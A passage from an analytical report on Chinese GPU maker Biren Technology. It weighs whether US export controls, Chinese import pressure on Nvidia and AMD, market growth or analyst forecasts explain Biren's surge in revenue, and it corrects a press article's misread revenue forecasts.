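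The projects that Biren describes in most detail, such as the 2,048-GPU cluster at a national-level computing centre, have some public involvement. In 2026 Biren also reported a "landmark" cluster of domestic AI chips in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region. It built the cluster with partners to serve manufacturers, aerospace companies and the electronics industry, but did not disclose the owner or the price.

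Biren also received other kinds of government support. China's industry ministry chose a cluster design by Biren, Shanghai INESA and ZTE as a model project for the industries of the future, according to the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba. Shanghai INESA belongs to the city government, and one of its businesses runs a joint laboratory for domestic AI with Biren. State-backed funds from Shanghai and Guangzhou have invested in Biren. Local authorities paid the company RMB269.4 million in subsidies in 2025, up from RMB58.2 million. Biren recorded these subsidies separately from revenue.

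None of this required anyone to buy Biren's chips, though the ministry's award may have reassured public buyers. Laoyaoba also gave a practical reason to buy such a cluster. High-end computing power was in short supply, and data centres were expanding with whatever mix of chips they could get, so they ended up with separate groups of machines that could not work together. The design lets different makes of chip work on the same task. A customer that could not get more Nvidia accelerators could therefore add Biren's without discarding the ones it had. This is one way a shortage of American chips could have led to sales for Biren.

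Blackwood argued that procurement demand, not a policy mandate, now drives adoption. The customer lists provide some evidence for this in 2026, when private internet companies became more prominent, but much less for the second half of 2025. Biren has not said whether its five large customers in 2025 were public or private, and it did not mention internet companies among its buyers at the time.

Even knowing the type of buyer would not show whether demand or policy explains the purchases. A state-owned telecom operator may need computing power for its own paying customers and choose Biren on price. A private company may prefer Nvidia but buy Biren's chips because Chinese officials have told it to use domestic ones. Both buyers need computing power, and policy may still influence which chip they choose. Blackwood therefore separates demand from policy too sharply, and Biren's disclosures cannot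 show which mattered more.

### Deliveries to internet companies

Biren Technology reported that it had qualified as a supplier to "major internet customers" and had begun "volume delivery". If so, the change is important because internet companies run some of China's largest data centres and can choose among several suppliers.

The statement does mean that Biren had got beyond demonstrations. According to the prospectus, a prospective customer first receives samples and test results, then signs a cooperation agreement and tries the system on its own work, checking accuracy, stability and how easily its programmers can use the software. It places a binding order only after these trials. Deliveries in volume imply that more than one internet company had placed binding orders by the summer of 2026.

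But Biren did not name the companies or say how many chips it had shipped, and "volume" has no fixed meaning. Some of the deliveries may not be in the first-half figures, because Biren books revenue only after customers accept the products. It seems to expect most of the benefit later, since it said the deliveries open up "greater headroom for revenue growth". Biren also did not say whether its chips replaced Nvidia's or were used alongside them, which matters most for the press explanation.

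Biren gave investors a similar account when it sold new shares in July. According to The Standard's *Biren Technology plans to raise nearly 707 billion through first placing* (the sum was HK$7.07 billion), the company said it needed more money than it had foreseen in January. Its reasons included faster market adoption, larger commitments for its next generation of chips, and more customers testing its products, though those still testing had not yet bought.

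## What official rules and supplier statements show about Nvidia and AMD

In April 2025, the US government stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their main AI chips for China, but it began licensing those sales about four months later. Since then, China's government has done more than the US government to keep the chips out. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of AI chips to China in a single quarter, about 13 times Biren's revenue for the first half of 2026. That quarter was half over on 10 September 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that both companies had left the market.

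US restrictions on chip sales to China are better documented than Chinese ones. The US government publishes its export rules, and Nvidia and AMD must tell investors when those rules cost them a lot of money. The Chinese government has published very little about keeping American chips out, so most accounts of its policy come from journalists' unnamed sources. Nvidia's and AMD's sales figures help check those accounts.

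### American rules up to the H20 ban

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules for the US Commerce Department, first restricted AI accelerators for China in October 2022. Its rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored at least 4,800 for processing speed. BIS calculated that score by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which were as fast at arithmetic but had slower links to other chips, so it could sell them without a licence.

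BIS closed that gap in October 2023, the same day it put Biren on the Entity List. It dropped the condition about links and added a measure of speed relative to the chip's size. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, which BIS would normally refuse. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's speed by the BIS measure, but it could read its memory faster than the H100, which made it useful for inference.

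On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. AMD needed one for its own reduced-performance chip, the MI308. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the requirement as a bargaining chip in the tariff dispute between the two countries. The government issued no licences at first, so the requirement was effectively a ban.

Nvidia's accounts show roughly how much business the restriction interrupted. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to 27 April 2025, before the restriction took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could no longer sell and components it had promised to buy. It had expected about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter, but sold none to customers in China. AMD's charge for the MI308 was about $800 million.

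In mid-July, both companies announced that American officials had promised them licences. The government issued the first ones in August, after the companies agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales. Yet Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter to 26 October. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said large orders had not materialised because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

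American rules therefore explain why Nvidia sold no H20s to China between April and August 2025, but not why it sold so few afterwards. In October, buyers willing to accept an H20 faced mainly Chinese obstacles. American rules still had an effect because the H20 was a weak substitute for the chips many customers wanted. Throughout 2025, those rules barred Nvidia from selling the H100, the H200 or its newer Blackwell chips to China.

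### Chinese pressure on buyers

The Chinese government took two public steps against Nvidia in 2025. On 31 July, the country's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September, the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in connection with an earlier takeover. Neither step prohibited anyone from buying Nvidia's chips.

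The stronger measures are known only from press reports based on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government-related work. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made less powerful for China. The newspaper reported in October that customs officers had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

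Nvidia's $50 million in sales of the chip that quarter fits these reports well. The company had licences, and Chinese customers had been buying billions of dollars' worth of it six months earlier. Such a large, sudden drop in demand would be hard to explain without official pressure.

Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, cited people familiar with the matter who said Chinese companies had shown little interest in the RTX 6000D because they hoped the US government would allow more powerful chips. The lack of orders could therefore reflect official instructions, commercial judgement or both. The difference matters for Biren because a company waiting for better Nvidia chips might have bought nothing in the meantime, whereas one that officials had told to buy Chinese products would have had to look for a Chinese supplier.

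Officials were also discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips before Biren's sales surged. Bloomberg reported similar advice in September 2024, but Nvidia then sold billions of dollars' worth of H20 chips. Such advice evidently had little effect until officials enforced it more strictly in the second half of 2025.

AMD's results suggest that China had not completely blocked imports of American accelerators. The company reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, after the reported customs checks had begun. That is about RMB2.6 billion, two and a half times Biren's revenue for the whole year. AMD expected roughly another $100 million in the first quarter of 2026. It did not name the Chinese customers.

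### From the H200 decision to the halt in November 2026

In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 by the BIS measure, so this was a much larger concession than the previous summer's licences. The decision followed a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

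In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began judging each application individually. Exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short, and they could send China no more than half the volume they sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The US government took a share of the proceeds through a 25% tariff, charged when the chips entered the country on their way from the factory in Taiwan. It eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

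In February, Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned anything from US-licensed H200 sales and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, said in mid-July that deliveries had begun but in very limited numbers, according to Caixin. Very few H200s can therefore have reached Chinese customers under these licenses in the first half of 2026.

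AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. One source said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips in recent months. Nvidia and the two Chinese government bodies responsible did not respond to requests for comment.

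The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. According to the same report, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. The earlier price was about $37,000 per card, including a share of the server. At that price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would pay for only about 65,000 cards, or 130,000 at half the price. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the revenue from the other chips, or may have sold them in another period, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. Even a much smaller stockpile would suggest that Chinese import approval was the bottleneck, since the US government had already licensed the sales.

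The technology publication The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of Nvidia's H200 for training AI models. It also reported that total approvals might be below 200,000 chips and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. If the report is right, the government was trying to give Chinese chipmakers a protected market where their products were good enough, while letting AI developers buy American chips for the harder work of training.

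Nvidia's sales to China then rose quickly for one quarter. In the three months to 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips there from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping them. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, noted that the company's forecast included no revenue from Chinese data centres.

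Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. With so many chips apparently waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little commercial reason to send more. Nvidia was also under pressure at home. Huang had resigned the week before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported heightened scrutiny of the company's sales to China. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted the committee's new chair, Harvey Jones, on national security "making major changes in our marketplace".

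*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) interpreted the halt as Nvidia's own choice to give up some revenue and stop testing the US government's patience. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reported that Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, thought the new committee might lead the company to restrict itself further and gradually lose its competitive edge. Both interpretations are plausible, but neither has direct support from Nvidia. The halt also came four and a half months after Biren's half-year ended, so it cannot have contributed to Biren's 2,000% growth.

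### Whether Nvidia and AMD left the market

"Exit" is a fair description of what happened to Nvidia's data-centre business in China between late April 2025 and June 2026. Quarterly sales fell from $4.6 billion to almost nothing, and Huang has said the company's market share there went from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. But the word was wrong when Tom's Hardware used it in September 2026, because Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there that quarter. That was only about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion, but it was large by the standards of Chinese chip designers. The halt in November made the description more accurate again.

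AMD did not exit China, at least until early 2026. It lost its MI308 sales there from April 2025 until the first licences were granted, then sold more of the chips to China in one quarter than Biren sold of all its products in a year. Before the restriction, AMD was a small supplier in China compared with Nvidia, so its absence would have left a much smaller gap than Nvidia's.

Nvidia also kept taking Chinese orders for other products. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and carried by BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is for powerful desktop computers, and American rules allowed its sale to China. The same rules required a licence for sales of the H200 and banned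 sales of the B300, a Blackwell data-centre chip.

Those orders cannot have taken sales from Biren in the first half of 2026. Stan reported that Nvidia had told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from early 2027, and had warned that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. Chinese orders totalled more than six million cards, but one source said Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027. Two of the sources expected it to give much of its manufacturing capacity to Rubin, its next data-centre platform. Limited production may therefore also prevent Chinese customers from getting Nvidia chips, even where both governments allow the sale.

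Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore and running their models there over the internet. American rules allowed much of this until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on physical shipments.

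The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, added up across linked sites. That is about 760 H200s, fewer than the 1,024 GPUs in Biren's Nanjing cluster. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS saw a risk that buyers would divert them.

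The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rules to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, Technopolis News reported. Not all of that revenue comes from Chinese customers, but the estimate suggests that they were using far more Nvidia hardware abroad than they were importing. The press explanation omits this overseas use. A large AI developer that lost access to the H20 in 2025 could rent better chips overseas, so it did not necessarily need a Chinese supplier. Renting overseas would have been much less useful to state-backed computing centres and telecom operators, which buy equipment to run in China. Biren's customers in 2025 included both kinds of organisation.

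### Comparing the dates with Biren's sales

If the loss of American chips drove Biren's growth, its sales should have risen some months after those chips became unavailable. The table shows the main policy changes alongside Biren's revenue.

| Half-year | American rules | Chinese restrictions | Biren's revenue (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | H20 on sale; A800 and H800 banned since October 2023 | None with much effect | 39.3 |
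| July–December 2024 | H20 on sale | Reported advice to avoid the H20 | 297.5 |
| January–June 2025 | H20 and MI308 on sale until April, then blocked | Little visible effect on sales | 58.9 |
| July–December 2025 | H20 and MI308 blocked until August, then sold under licence | Reported pressure on buyers, customs checks and a ban in state-funded data centres | 975.7 |
| January–June 2026 | H200 sales possible under licence from January | Large-scale H200 imports withheld | 1,235.5 |

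Biren's low revenue in early 2025 is compatible with the press explanation, even though the H20 ban began in that half. The H20 was on sale for more than half of the period, and Nvidia's H20 sales in a single quarter were over 500 times Biren's total revenue for the six months. Customers who lost access in April would then have needed time to choose another supplier, place an order and test the system. A customer that began looking in late April would probably have accepted its system between August and December, when Biren's revenue rose.

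Many customers also had a stock of Nvidia chips to use up. They would still have been putting some of the H20s they bought in early 2025 into servers that summer, so they may not have felt the shortage immediately. A delay between the ban and Biren's growth was therefore to be expected, and it doesn't count against the press explanation.

The lost H20 sales were also large enough to account for Biren's revenue. Nvidia had expected to sell about $8 billion of the chips, or roughly RMB54 billion, in the three months after April 2025. Biren's entire revenue in the second half of the year was less than 2% of that, so customers would have needed to redirect only 2% of their planned H20 spending to Biren. Because that share is so small, these figures alone cannot confirm that they did.

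The dates fit Chinese pressure on buyers just as well. The customers behind Biren's strong fourth quarter probably placed their orders between about June and September. The American ban was still in force at the start of that period, and by the end Chinese officials were reportedly telling companies not to buy the H20. Biren does not publish orders by month, so outsiders can't divide the growth between the two causes. The rule for state-funded data centres came too late for most of these purchases, but it may have influenced some of the RMB821.8 million in binding orders that Biren held in mid-December.

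Neither cause was necessary for a jump in the second half. Biren's revenue rose more than sevenfold between the first and second halves of 2024, although customers could buy the H20 throughout that year. The jump within 2025 may therefore partly reflect how Biren's customers normally plan and accept projects. But seasonal timing does not explain why revenue in the second half of 2025 was RMB678 million higher than in the same months of 2024. A change in the supply of American chips could account for some or all of that difference.

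The October 2023 rule took Nvidia's A800 and H800 off the Chinese market, as the April 2025 requirement later did with the H20, but Biren's revenue in the half-year after the 2023 rule was only RMB39.3 million. Customers could soon buy the H20 instead. The US had also just added Biren to the Entity List, and the company had few products to offer. The removal of competing chips evidently did not help Biren much until it had chips of its own to sell.

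Biren had them by 2025, and it was already building up inventories in the first half of the year. A chip designer usually has to order components and manufacturing months ahead, so some of that preparation probably began before the H20 ban in April. That would mean Biren was expecting higher sales anyway. It might have sold the same chips with the H20 still available, but probably to fewer customers or at lower prices.

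American policy explains less of the growth in 2026. The US government had agreed to allow the H200, a much better chip than the H20, so customers should have begun to hold back orders if American controls were all that protected Biren. Revenue instead rose by another 27%, partly because customers had committed to many of the purchases by mid-December 2025, only days after Trump's announcement. The Chinese government also let in very few H200s before July. Any benefit Biren got from Nvidia's absence in this half therefore came more from Chinese import policy than from American export controls.

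Biren's results for the second half of 2026 will provide a better test of whether its growth depends on Nvidia's absence. Most of Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales went to large internet companies, a type of customer Biren had just begun to supply. Chinese officials were reportedly reserving the H200 for training, and Biren credited its own training products for raising its gross margin from its early 2025 level. If Biren's sales to internet companies keep growing in the second half, they must depend on more than Nvidia's absence. A fall would be harder to interpret, because Biren's revenue changes a lot from quarter to quarter even without new competition.

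### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

Huang was the best-known critic of the controls. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. He argues that, besides reducing Nvidia's revenue, the controls lead Chinese customers to buy from Chinese suppliers, which can spend the money on better products. The customers also adapt their software to those products, which gives them less reason to return to Nvidia's CUDA later. Biren is a small example of both effects, since it spends most of its revenue on research and has helped AI developers move their work to its own platform.

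Huang had a financial interest in this argument, but Chinese companies' orders and purchases support part of it. They ordered $35 billion of desktop cards because they could not get enough data-centre chips. They also paid intermediaries about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers, and by late October sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with the banned Blackwell chips. These customers would presumably buy more from Nvidia and less from Chinese suppliers if they could choose freely.

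Chinese buyers might not have had a free choice of chips even without American controls. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's experience with the H20 and H200 supports this, because most of the expected sales did not happen even after the US government relaxed its rules on each chip. Lifting every US restriction might therefore recover much less of the market than Huang suggested.

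The American controls may partly explain the Chinese government's caution. American officials had allowed the H20, banned it without notice and allowed it again within about four months, which would make any government wary of depending on it. But China was already trying to replace foreign chips years before October 2022. The controls probably made that policy more urgent and gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to cooperate. How China would have treated Nvidia without them is a matter of judgement, because Chinese customers have not recently been able to buy its best products freely.

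Supporters of the controls mostly have a different aim from the one that Huang criticised. Morrison Foerster described the policy as meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for developing the most advanced AI models. By that standard, a Chinese chipmaker's growth counts against the controls only if its chips replace most of the computing power that the controls removed. Biren's chips fell far short of that, because its sales in the second half of 2025 were worth less than a fiftieth of the H20s that Nvidia had expected to sell in a single quarter. Growth of 2,000% at Biren is therefore compatible with a severe shortage of computing power in China.

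Workarounds are a bigger worry for the policy's supporters. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on banned Grace Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-rules lawyer, said this may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, Chinese chipmakers' potential customers had more American chips than the import figures suggest, and the controls helped those chipmakers less. The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route. Fisher-Owens expected it to push some overseas data centres towards Nvidia's competitors. Chinese customers who lose their rented chips may also turn to suppliers such as Biren.

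Huang's argument is strongest for a chip designer that has enough production capacity to meet the extra demand. When capacity is short, keeping Nvidia out mainly means that customers wait longer for Chinese chips or rent computing power abroad.

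## What market estimates and forecasts say

Biren's revenue tripled in 2025, but the company still had only about 0.3% of China's AI chip market. Blackwood's September article on Biren's results cited Nvidia's 2024 market share without giving the year, and included revenue forecasts for Biren that were ten times too high.

### How analysts estimate market share

Nobody publishes a full record of AI chip sales in China, so consultancies estimate them. Biren commissioned estimates for its prospectus from China Insights Consultancy (CIC), which drew on listed companies' annual reports, interviews with industry experts and data from a government research institute. A supplier's market share is its sales divided by the estimated total, so an error in the total distorts every share.

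The result also depends on whether the analyst counts revenue or chips. CIC counted revenue, which gives more weight to suppliers of expensive products. Counting revenue also favours companies that sell whole clusters, as Biren does, because the price includes servers and networking equipment from other manufacturers. Some Chinese internet companies design chips for their own data centres, and an analyst who counts revenue has to assign those chips a notional price or leave them out.

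The choice of chips to count can matter even more. CIC's broadest category, "intelligent computing chips", covers GPGPUs, ASICs (chips designed for a narrow range of tasks) and FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer can rearrange after manufacture), but excludes chips for devices such as self-driving cars. CIC put this market at $30.1 billion in 2024, including $23.5 billion for GPGPUs.

Nvidia had 76% of the whole market that year and 98% of the GPGPU segment, while Biren had 0.16% and 0.2%, according to prospectus figures reported in *Chinese GPU Maker Biren Seeks Up to USD630 Million in Hong Kong* (Dou, 2025). Nvidia's share is much higher in the GPGPU segment because analysts usually class the chips of Huawei, its main Chinese rival, as ASICs.

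Chinese suppliers had about 20% of the whole market in 2024, or roughly $6 billion. Nvidia had nearly all of the GPGPU segment, so at most about $0.6 billion of Chinese suppliers' sales can have come from GPGPUs. The other nine-tenths or so came from other types of chip. Customers who lost access to Nvidia in 2025 therefore had a much larger supply of Chinese ASICs available to them than of Chinese GPGPUs like Biren's.

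### Nvidia's 97.6% share

Blackwood's figure of 97.6% for Nvidia's share of GPGPU sales is almost certainly CIC's estimate for 2024, although Blackwood gave it in the present tense, which clashed with the Tom's Hardware headline about Nvidia's exit. The figure rounds to the 98% in Dou's article. It also fits CIC's estimate for the whole market. GPGPUs made up 78.1% of AI chip sales in 2024, and 97.6% of that is 76.2% of all AI chip sales.

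Dating the 97.6% figure resolves the contradiction, because Nvidia's sales to China collapsed in 2025. Nvidia's share of new sales in the first half of 2026 must have been far lower, although Chinese data centres were still running chips it had sold earlier.

Blackwood also concluded from the 97.6% figure that Biren had "enormous room" to take sales from Nvidia. By September 2026, Nvidia had already lost most of those sales, and Biren was competing for them mainly with Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

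### Biren's share since 2024

Biren's 2025 revenue of RMB1,034.6 million was about $144 million at that year's exchange rate. CIC had forecast a $50.4 billion market for 2025, which gives Biren a 0.29% share. Its share of the GPGPU segment was about 0.35%. The same calculation for 2024 gives 0.16%, which matches CIC's published figure.

Biren's revenue in 2025 was 3.1 times that of 2024. On CIC's forecast, the whole market grew to 1.7 times its 2024 size, so Biren's share rose by a factor of about 1.8. This suggests, roughly, that rising demand across the market contributed nearly as much to Biren's growth as its gain in share.

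The split depends heavily on the $50.4 billion figure, which was a forecast and may not have fully accounted for the H20 sales Nvidia lost. If the market was actually $35 billion, it grew by only 16%, and most of Biren's growth came from a larger share. Even then, Biren could have taken share from other Chinese suppliers as well as Nvidia.

The prospectus also contained a longer-term forecast, in which Chinese suppliers' share rises from about 20% in 2024 to 60% in 2029 and the market reaches $201.2 billion. Their combined sales would then be about 20 times as high as in 2024. Replacing foreign chips would triple their sales, but market growth would contribute more, multiplying them by 6.7.

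Tom's Hardware cited a different estimate, from the research firm TrendForce, that Biren had less than 3% of China's AI accelerator market in 2025. That is consistent with 0.3% but not very informative. If Biren's share by revenue had been close to 3%, the whole market would have been only about $5 billion, and Nvidia alone sold $4.6 billion of H20s in one quarter that year. The 3% is best treated as an upper limit, unless TrendForce counted chips rather than revenue or left out foreign suppliers.

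The most recent estimate comes from *Shanghai Biren Technology Co Ltd Ordinary Shares*, a report published by the investment research company Morningstar on 3 December 2026. Analysts Phelix Lee and Carlyn Tan ranked Biren fifth among suppliers of AI accelerators in China. They put its share of "domestic sales" at 1% and expected that share to peak near 5% by 2028.

Biren's share has not necessarily tripled since 2025, because the 1% and the 0.3% may measure different things. Biren's revenue in the twelve months to June 2026 was about $330 million, so Morningstar's 1% implies a market of about $33 billion, while CIC had forecast $79.4 billion for 2026. Morningstar may have counted only Chinese suppliers' sales, or it may have concluded that the market was much smaller than CIC expected.

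Morningstar explains the growth much as the press does, but emphasizes that Biren is a "secondary supplier with limited pricing power" benefiting from China's shortage of AI chips. On this view, customers come to Biren when they can't get enough chips from the suppliers they prefer. That would fit the fall in Biren's gross margin and its customers' small advance payments.

Buyers may also prefer other Chinese suppliers to Biren. Morningstar expected Biren's share to decline after 2028 as Huawei and the large internet companies expanded production of their own chips. If that is right, Biren's sales depend both on whether Nvidia can sell in China and on how many chips Huawei can make. US controls on chipmaking equipment may limit Huawei's output, so they could help Biren in a second way that the press explanation leaves out.

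### Forecasts of Biren's revenue

Blackwood reported that analysts expected Biren's revenue to reach $4.09 billion in 2026, $13.39 billion in 2027 and $27.38 billion in 2028, with growth of 165%, 228% and 104%. The growth rates for 2027 and 2028 match these amounts, but the 2026 amount doesn't fit Biren's 2025 revenue, which Tom's Hardware put at $154 million. Growth of 165% would bring that to $409 million.

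The likely cause is a mistranslated unit. Chinese brokers usually state revenue in *yi*, which means 100 million. A forecast of 27.4 *yi* is RMB2.74 billion, or $409 million. Someone who read *yi* as "billion" would get RMB27.4 billion, which converts to the $4.09 billion in the article. Blackwood did not name the broker, but the growth rates are enough to estimate the original forecast.

The uncorrected figures are also implausible. Biren had revenue of $184 million in the first half of 2026, so it would need about 21 times as much in the second half to reach $4.09 billion. The corrected forecast requires second-half revenue to be 22% higher than in the first half, which is easily achievable if the pattern of earlier years continues.

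*Biren bets on China’s AI silicon independence*, published by Jon Peddie Research earlier in 2026, gave a more modest forecast. It set a target price of HK$74.43 a share, equal to 20 times expected revenue for 2027. Biren had 2,438.9 million shares at the end of June, according to its monthly return to the Hong Kong exchange, *股份發行人及根據《上市規則》第十九B章上市的香港預託證券發行人的證券變動月報表* (壁仞科技, 2026). The target price therefore implies 2027 revenue of about HK$9.1 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is close to the corrected $1.34 billion and far below $13.39 billion.

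The table compares these forecasts with an earlier one by the Chinese broker SWS Research (2026). The figures for Peddie follow from the target price and the forecast growth rate.

| Revenue forecast (RMB million) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWS Research | 2,021 | 3,951 | – |
| Peddie | – | about 7,800 | about 13,800 |
| Blackwood, as printed | 27,400 | 89,700 | 183,400 |
| Blackwood, corrected | 2,740 | 8,970 | 18,340 |

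Even without the printing error, the highest forecast for 2027 is more than twice the lowest. This is partly because SWS Research made its forecast in February, before Biren published its 2025 results. SWS expected 2025 revenue of RMB945 million, and the actual figure was 9% higher. Its 2026 forecast now looks too low as well, since Biren's revenue in the first six months was already 61% of it.

However, SWS Research was too optimistic about margins. It assumed a gross margin of 50% on GPGPU products in 2026, but Biren's overall margin in the first half was 42.7%. The two errors have roughly cancelled out so far. Biren's first-half gross profit of RMB527 million and its adjusted loss were each about half of what the broker's assumptions imply for the full year.

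Peddie's forecast requires Biren's revenue per chip to rise by roughly 65% between 2025 and 2028. In the forecast, the number of chips sold grows about eightfold, from an estimated 13,100 to 106,000, while revenue grows by 137% a year, or about thirteenfold overall. Biren could earn that much more per chip by selling newer and faster products, but this would be difficult for a supplier with as little power over prices as Morningstar described.

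The timing of those products is also a problem. Peddie expected volume shipments of a "BR300" series from the second half of 2026 and warned that a delay into 2027 would significantly weaken the financial case. As of mid-2026, Biren had not yet begun producing the preceding BR20X series. SWS Research assumed that BR20X sales would take off in 2027 and BR30X sales in 2028, so its forecast already included the delay Peddie warned about.

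All three forecasts show Biren breaking even or making an adjusted profit in 2027, but they differ on the amount. SWS Research expected a profit of RMB74 million. The amount in Blackwood's article, divided by ten, is $173 million, or about RMB1.2 billion. A small error in SWS's revenue or margin forecast could turn its projected profit into a loss.

Biren's net loss and adjusted loss both fell within the company's forecast ranges. Blackwood noted this but also wrote, incorrectly, in the same article that the shrinking losses were "running ahead of the company's own guidance".

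Quarterly figures on financial websites can mislead anyone forecasting the second half. Google Finance's *Shanghai Biren Technology Co Ltd* lists revenue of RMB617.77 million for each of the first two quarters of 2026, which is the half-year total divided by two. These figures make sales look flat, although most of the revenue came in the second quarter.

### What the share price implies

Share prices also reflect forecasts, because investors pay for the revenue and profits they expect. Biren's shares closed their first day of trading up 76% at about HK$34.46, after a high of HK$42.88 reported by 南木 (2026) in *壁仞科技正式登陆港交所,上市首日收涨75.82%*.

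Such a rise was not unusual at the time. Dou noted that Moore Threads had gained 425% and MetaX 693% on their first days in Shanghai the previous month. In Hong Kong, about two-thirds of 56 recent listings had risen on their first day, and nearly 30% of those had at least doubled, according to The Standard's *Birens Hong Kong IPO retail tranche oversubscribed nearly 1900 times*. Biren's first-day gain therefore reflects general demand for new shares as much as any judgement about its sales.

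The share price later rose as high as HK$70.75. By 25 September it had fallen to HK$38.16, 46% below that peak and slightly lower than after the profit alert in August. Investors had known the approximate 2,000% growth figure since mid-August, and it did not produce a lasting rise.

Brokers expected much more moderate growth for the full year. Lee calculated in August that Biren's market value was about 37 times the revenue brokers expected for 2026. At HK$38.98 a share, the company was worth about HK$101 billion, so the brokers' forecasts averaged roughly RMB2.3 billion, about 125% more than 2025 revenue. That would make revenue slightly lower in the second half of 2026 than in the first, which suggests that some brokers had not yet updated their forecasts.

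A ratio of 37 is high, though it was low for a Chinese GPU company. Lee put Moore Threads at 75 times expected sales and MetaX at 90, and attributed their higher ratios to the scarcity of GPU makers listed on the mainland. Tianshu Zhixin, listed in Hong Kong like Biren, traded at 35 times. Because the ratio depends so much on where a company is listed, it is a poor measure of how fast investors expect the company to grow.

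Biren's market value provides another check on the forecasts. It was HK$98.9 billion, or about $12.6 billion, on 25 September. Blackwood's article forecast an adjusted profit of $5.68 billion for 2028, which would have valued the company at only about 2.2 times that year's profit. With the corrected forecast of $568 million, the multiple was about 22.

Chip shares fell in autumn 2026 for reasons largely unrelated to Nvidia's access to China. On 13 October, Gilchrist (2026), in *Chip Stocks Fall as Chinese Competition and AI Speculation Risks Grow*, linked a sector-wide fall to a technical advance claimed by the Chinese memory maker CXMT and to an industry leader's comments. In early November, the research firm Citrini recommended overlooked companies in the wider economy instead of the usual AI shares. Asian markets moved in the same direction that day, according to MarketWatch's *Research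 firm declares 'end of the AI trade as we know it'* (2026).

Falling share prices matter to Biren because it has paid for much of its expansion by issuing shares, and at a lower price it must issue more of them to raise the same amount. It had 2,730.1 million shares at the end of November, 12% more than in June, according to Biren Technology's *壁仞科技:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). The July share sale accounts for 153 million of the increase and staff awards for 8 million. The remaining 130 million were also new Hong Kong shares, issued before November. Biren's revenue now has to grow by 12% to keep revenue per share the same.

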